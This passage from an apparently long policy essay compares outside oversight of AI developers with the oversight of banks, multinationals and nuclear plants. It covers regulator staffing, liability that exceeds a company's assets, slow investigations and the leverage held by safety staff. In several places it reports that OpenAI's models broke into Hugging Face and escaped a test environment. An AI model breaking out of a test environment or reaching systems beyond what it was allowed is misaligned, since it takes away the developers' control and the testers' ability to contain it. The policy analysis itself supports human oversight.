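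OpenAI must also report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published the first report by September, though the year had several weeks left. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when the committee delayed models, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in, and what staff it has. California's agreement doesn't require any of these details, so a report about charitable grants and new products might satisfy it.

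The attorneys general don't have to wait for the report. California's can raise the same questions at the quarterly meetings, and OpenAI has promised timely information about its operations. But nothing about those meetings is public, so if an official has already pressed OpenAI about the tests in June and July, its executives may have become more careful for reasons outsiders can't see. Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and the dates of the committee's two delays would be an easy place to start.

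## Where does the comparison with banks and multinationals break down?

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI in 2025 because the company needed them not to block its restructuring. Bank supervisors don't need such an opportunity, because they examine banks routinely and no bank can operate without a licence. Most of the evidence on risk and compliance officers comes from banks, or from multinationals facing prosecutors who have handled hundreds of bribery cases. AI developers differ from both, sometimes in ways that help their safety teams.

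### Regulators with no licence to withdraw

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The bank had opened accounts without customers' consent. The cap lasted until June 2025, and until then executives who wanted the bank to grow needed a risk function that satisfied the Federal Reserve.

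AI developers need no licence, so no AI regulator has quite this power over them. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers the Office gained in August. The Office can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may include source code. It can also tell a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

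If a company offers commitments to deal with a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. Binding commitments could do for an AI safety team what the 2022 order did for Twitter's security staff. For example, a developer might commit that, after a model escapes, it will not restart tests until its safety team agrees in writing.

| | American bank supervisors | EU AI Office | California |
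|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Regular examinations, with dedicated teams for the largest banks | Documents and models on request | Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Staff | Thousands of examiners | 71 in two enforcement units | Eight planned posts at the Department of Justice |
| Power over the business | Can limit growth or activities | Can restrict or recall a model in the EU | Cannot stop a release |
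| Licence | Can withdraw it | None required | None required |

The European staff figure comes from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which adds that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. The two units would still be well short of the 160 people that the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. California's figure is an estimate from an analysis for the state Legislature, apparently of an earlier version of SB 53. The eight posts include legal secretaries and IT specialists. Together with outside consultants, they would cost about $2 million a year.

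These numbers look less alarming when compared with the number of companies. Only twelve had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, so the AI Office has about six people for each, although the same staff have other duties. Expertise is harder to supply than staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that over 40 people work in the office's safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Transformer's earlier *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the unit had no permanent head.

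On balance, outside enforcement is less likely to strengthen an AI safety team than it is to strengthen a bank's risk function, because AI regulators are weaker than bank regulators. The gap is much wider in California than in Europe.

### Disagreements that nobody can settle

A bank supervisor can often find out whether a risk officer was right. If a bank's model predicts that trading losses will exceed a certain limit on 1% of days, that should happen two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. If it happens ten times or more, supervisors presume under the Basel Committee's rules that the model is flawed, and the bank must hold more capital. A bribery prosecutor investigates something that has already happened and can look for the payment.

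An AI safety team usually argues about an event that has never occurred. Suppose the team puts the chance of a disaster at 2% per release and the executive puts it at 0.1%. The probability of ten releases without a disaster would be 82% if the team is right and 99% if the executive is, so that record would favour the executive's estimate by only about 1.2 to 1. A regulator who waited for enough releases to show which estimate was right would wait for decades, or until a disaster happened.

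A regulator will therefore struggle to back the team's judgment of how dangerous a model is. It can more easily confirm that the team ran the right tests and reported the results honestly. In one respect AI is easier to check than banking, because the AI Office can repeat a test on the same model, while a bank supervisor can't rerun a financial crisis. Smaller incidents also provide evidence. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody could dismiss an escape from a test environment as speculation.

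Outside enforcement is therefore more likely to help a team that says "we haven't finished testing" than one that says "this is too dangerous to release".

### Harm larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that companies therefore take too little care when the harm they might cause exceeds their assets. Somebody with $30,000, for example, treats an accident with a liability of $100,000 exactly like one with a liability of $30,000.

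In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases. L is the harm an accident would cause, and y is the company's assets. Society does best when the company chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x) × L

But a company that is liable for any accident, and cares only about its expected costs, minimises

x + p(x) × y

If a company's assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, it spends too little on preventing that harm. It may also take up an activity it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

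The largest AI developers are rich enough to pay for most accidents. OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion in September 2026, judging by the value of the nonprofit's stake, so it could pay for $1 billion in damage, the threshold in California's definition of a catastrophe. But developers might not be able to pay for the extreme disasters that safety teams worry about most.

Suppose a disaster would cause $4 trillion of harm, and a safeguard would cut its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents $20 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying for society at any lower price. But an $800 billion company that is liable for every accident can lose no more than it is worth, so the safeguard reduces its expected loss by only $4 billion. If the safeguard costs $10 billion, the safety team will lose the argument for buying it, even though the benefit to society exceeds the price.

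Shavell found that negligence rules, which make a company liable only if it failed to take proper care, reduce the problem. Under such a rule, the safeguard would free the company from all liability, which is worth 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion. That is still less than the safeguard's $10 billion cost, and courts have not yet settled what proper care means for a frontier model.

Bribery cases offer little guidance on harm too large for a company to pay for, because multinationals can pay a typical fine of $150 million. Banks can cause more harm than they can pay for, but supervisors make them hold a minimum of capital, which resembles one of Shavell's remedies. None of the main AI laws appears to require capital or insurance against a catastrophe. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains that compulsory insurance tends to make companies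 more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if they can't. A safety team would gain some influence if an insurer relied on its findings to set the premium, but few insurers can judge such findings yet.

Shavell's other remedies include criminal penalties and rules that require precautions before anyone gets hurt. A fine for skipping a test can deter even if it is far smaller than the company's assets, as long as the regulator is likely to notice. Such rules suit a safety team because they apply even if the release turns out to be harmless. But they depend on what the regulator knows, and a company that follows them still doesn't pay for the risk that remains. Shavell (1983) concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that liability and regulation generally work best together, because regulators know too little and liability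 deters too weakly.

### Investigations slower than releases

In early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still assessing the company's answers to its October questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings might not begin until January.

A decision could take years. The European Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine in December 2025. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release six more during an investigation that long. The model that safety staff had warned about would be obsolete before the Commission decided whether their warning was justified.

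Banking cases are slow too, as the bans at Xinja show, but a supervisor can restrict a bank while investigating it. An AI executive deciding whether to release next week has little reason to fear a fine that may arrive two years later. Because AI release decisions move so quickly, penalties after the fact are less useful to a safety team than they would otherwise be, and waiting periods and conditions that apply before release are more useful.

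The early steps of an investigation may still matter. Christoph argues that online platforms began taking the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information, well before any fines. A developer that releases models often will also face the same officials again soon. If those officials ask why it ignored its safety staff last time, its executives have a reason to listen to the staff before the next release.

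### Staff who are hard to replace

Safety researchers can put more pressure on their employer than most compliance officers can. Few people can do their work, rival companies want to hire them, and many joined because they worry about the technology. They may also know more about the risks than their colleagues do. Critics of bank risk departments complain that traders understand the products better than the risk staff, but at an AI company, the person who found a dangerous capability may understand it better than anyone else there.

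But scarce staff don't always use their power to support safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the formal authority, but more than 700 of roughly 770 employees sided with Altman and threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days. Many employees also held shares that a mass departure could have made worthless. A safety team's threat to resign gives it power over an executive only if enough other people would leave too.

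Owning shares in the company also weakens the team's independence, because researchers then gain from a successful release. Many safety researchers also help build the models. They learn things from this work that an outside inspector would miss, but they may then have to tell the company that their own safeguard has failed.

These differences probably make enforcement more effective. The staff have information that regulators lack, and a researcher who can easily find another job has less to lose by reporting a violation. But the scarcity of such researchers also makes it hard for regulators to hire people who can understand the report. The staff's advantage would shrink if AI models took over more of the research.

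### Is nuclear power a better comparison?

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looks beyond finance for lessons about protecting AI systems. It compares American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the electricity grid and several other fields. It covers protection against theft, sabotage and misuse, but does not measure how much influence security staff have over executives.

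Outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a nuclear or chemical disaster, as they would from a disaster caused by an AI developer. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. Nuclear and chemical companies therefore have too little reason of their own to pay for protection. The nuclear regulator deals with this partly by licensing plants, and it can suspend or revoke the licence of a plant that breaks the rules.

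The health and defence cases show the risk of letting organisations report on themselves. The health department at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments of how well they protected patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations. The Department of Defense also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win contracts. California's AI law also lets developers report on themselves without an outside audit, so a developer's safety team may be the only check on what the company reports.

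Staffing also mattered. The health department at one point had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or one for about every 17,000. Mitch and colleagues note that there are few frontier developers, so a regulator could supervise them much more closely.

Legal backing can also disappear. Congress let the authority for the chemical-site rules expire in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them. Security managers at those sites lost a legal argument for precautions even though the danger had not changed, much as anti-bribery compliance officers did during the 2025 enforcement pause.

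Nuclear power is probably the better model for an AI regulator, because it combines licences, inspections and rules that apply before an accident. But the evidence from finance is better on whether executives listen to staff who warn them. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which rules produced the best security, let alone whether the rules made security managers more influential.

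### Would the law turn researchers into form-fillers?

Some people fear that legal duties will weaken safety teams because researchers would spend their time documenting tests instead of designing better ones, and lawyers would decide what the documents say. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing the steps makes them secure. Waldman found something similar in privacy offices. OpenAI's legal department already controls the company's legally binding framework, which is one sign of influence moving to lawyers.

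The reply is that a legal duty changes who has to justify themselves. Without such a duty, a researcher who wants two more weeks of testing must persuade the executive that the delay is worthwhile. If the law requires the test, the executive must explain why she wants to skip it, perhaps to a regulator. The guide by Kodama and Chen lists duties that a researcher could cite in such an argument. Clear rules can also save effort. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the strict rules for classified information were easier to follow because they left little to interpret.

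Testimony from AI staff is mostly about the period before the laws. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees who said their companies were lax about safety and security because they didn't want to slow down. In 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. They evidently thought a law would help, but they had not worked under one. People who sign open letters are also not a random sample of staff. There seems to be no comparable public statement from safety researchers who think the new laws waste their time, but researchers who are only bored by paperwork have little reason to publish one.

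The objection is strongest where a company submits a document that nobody qualified reads, which is a real risk in California with so few staff. It is weaker where the regulator asks follow-up questions. Before demanding access to a model, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" under the AI Act about the company's internal testing and safeguards. Lawyers can prepare for that meeting, but they would need the safety team to answer most of the questions. Officials could learn much about the team's authority by asking to hear from the people who ran the tests and noticing whether the company lets them speak freely.
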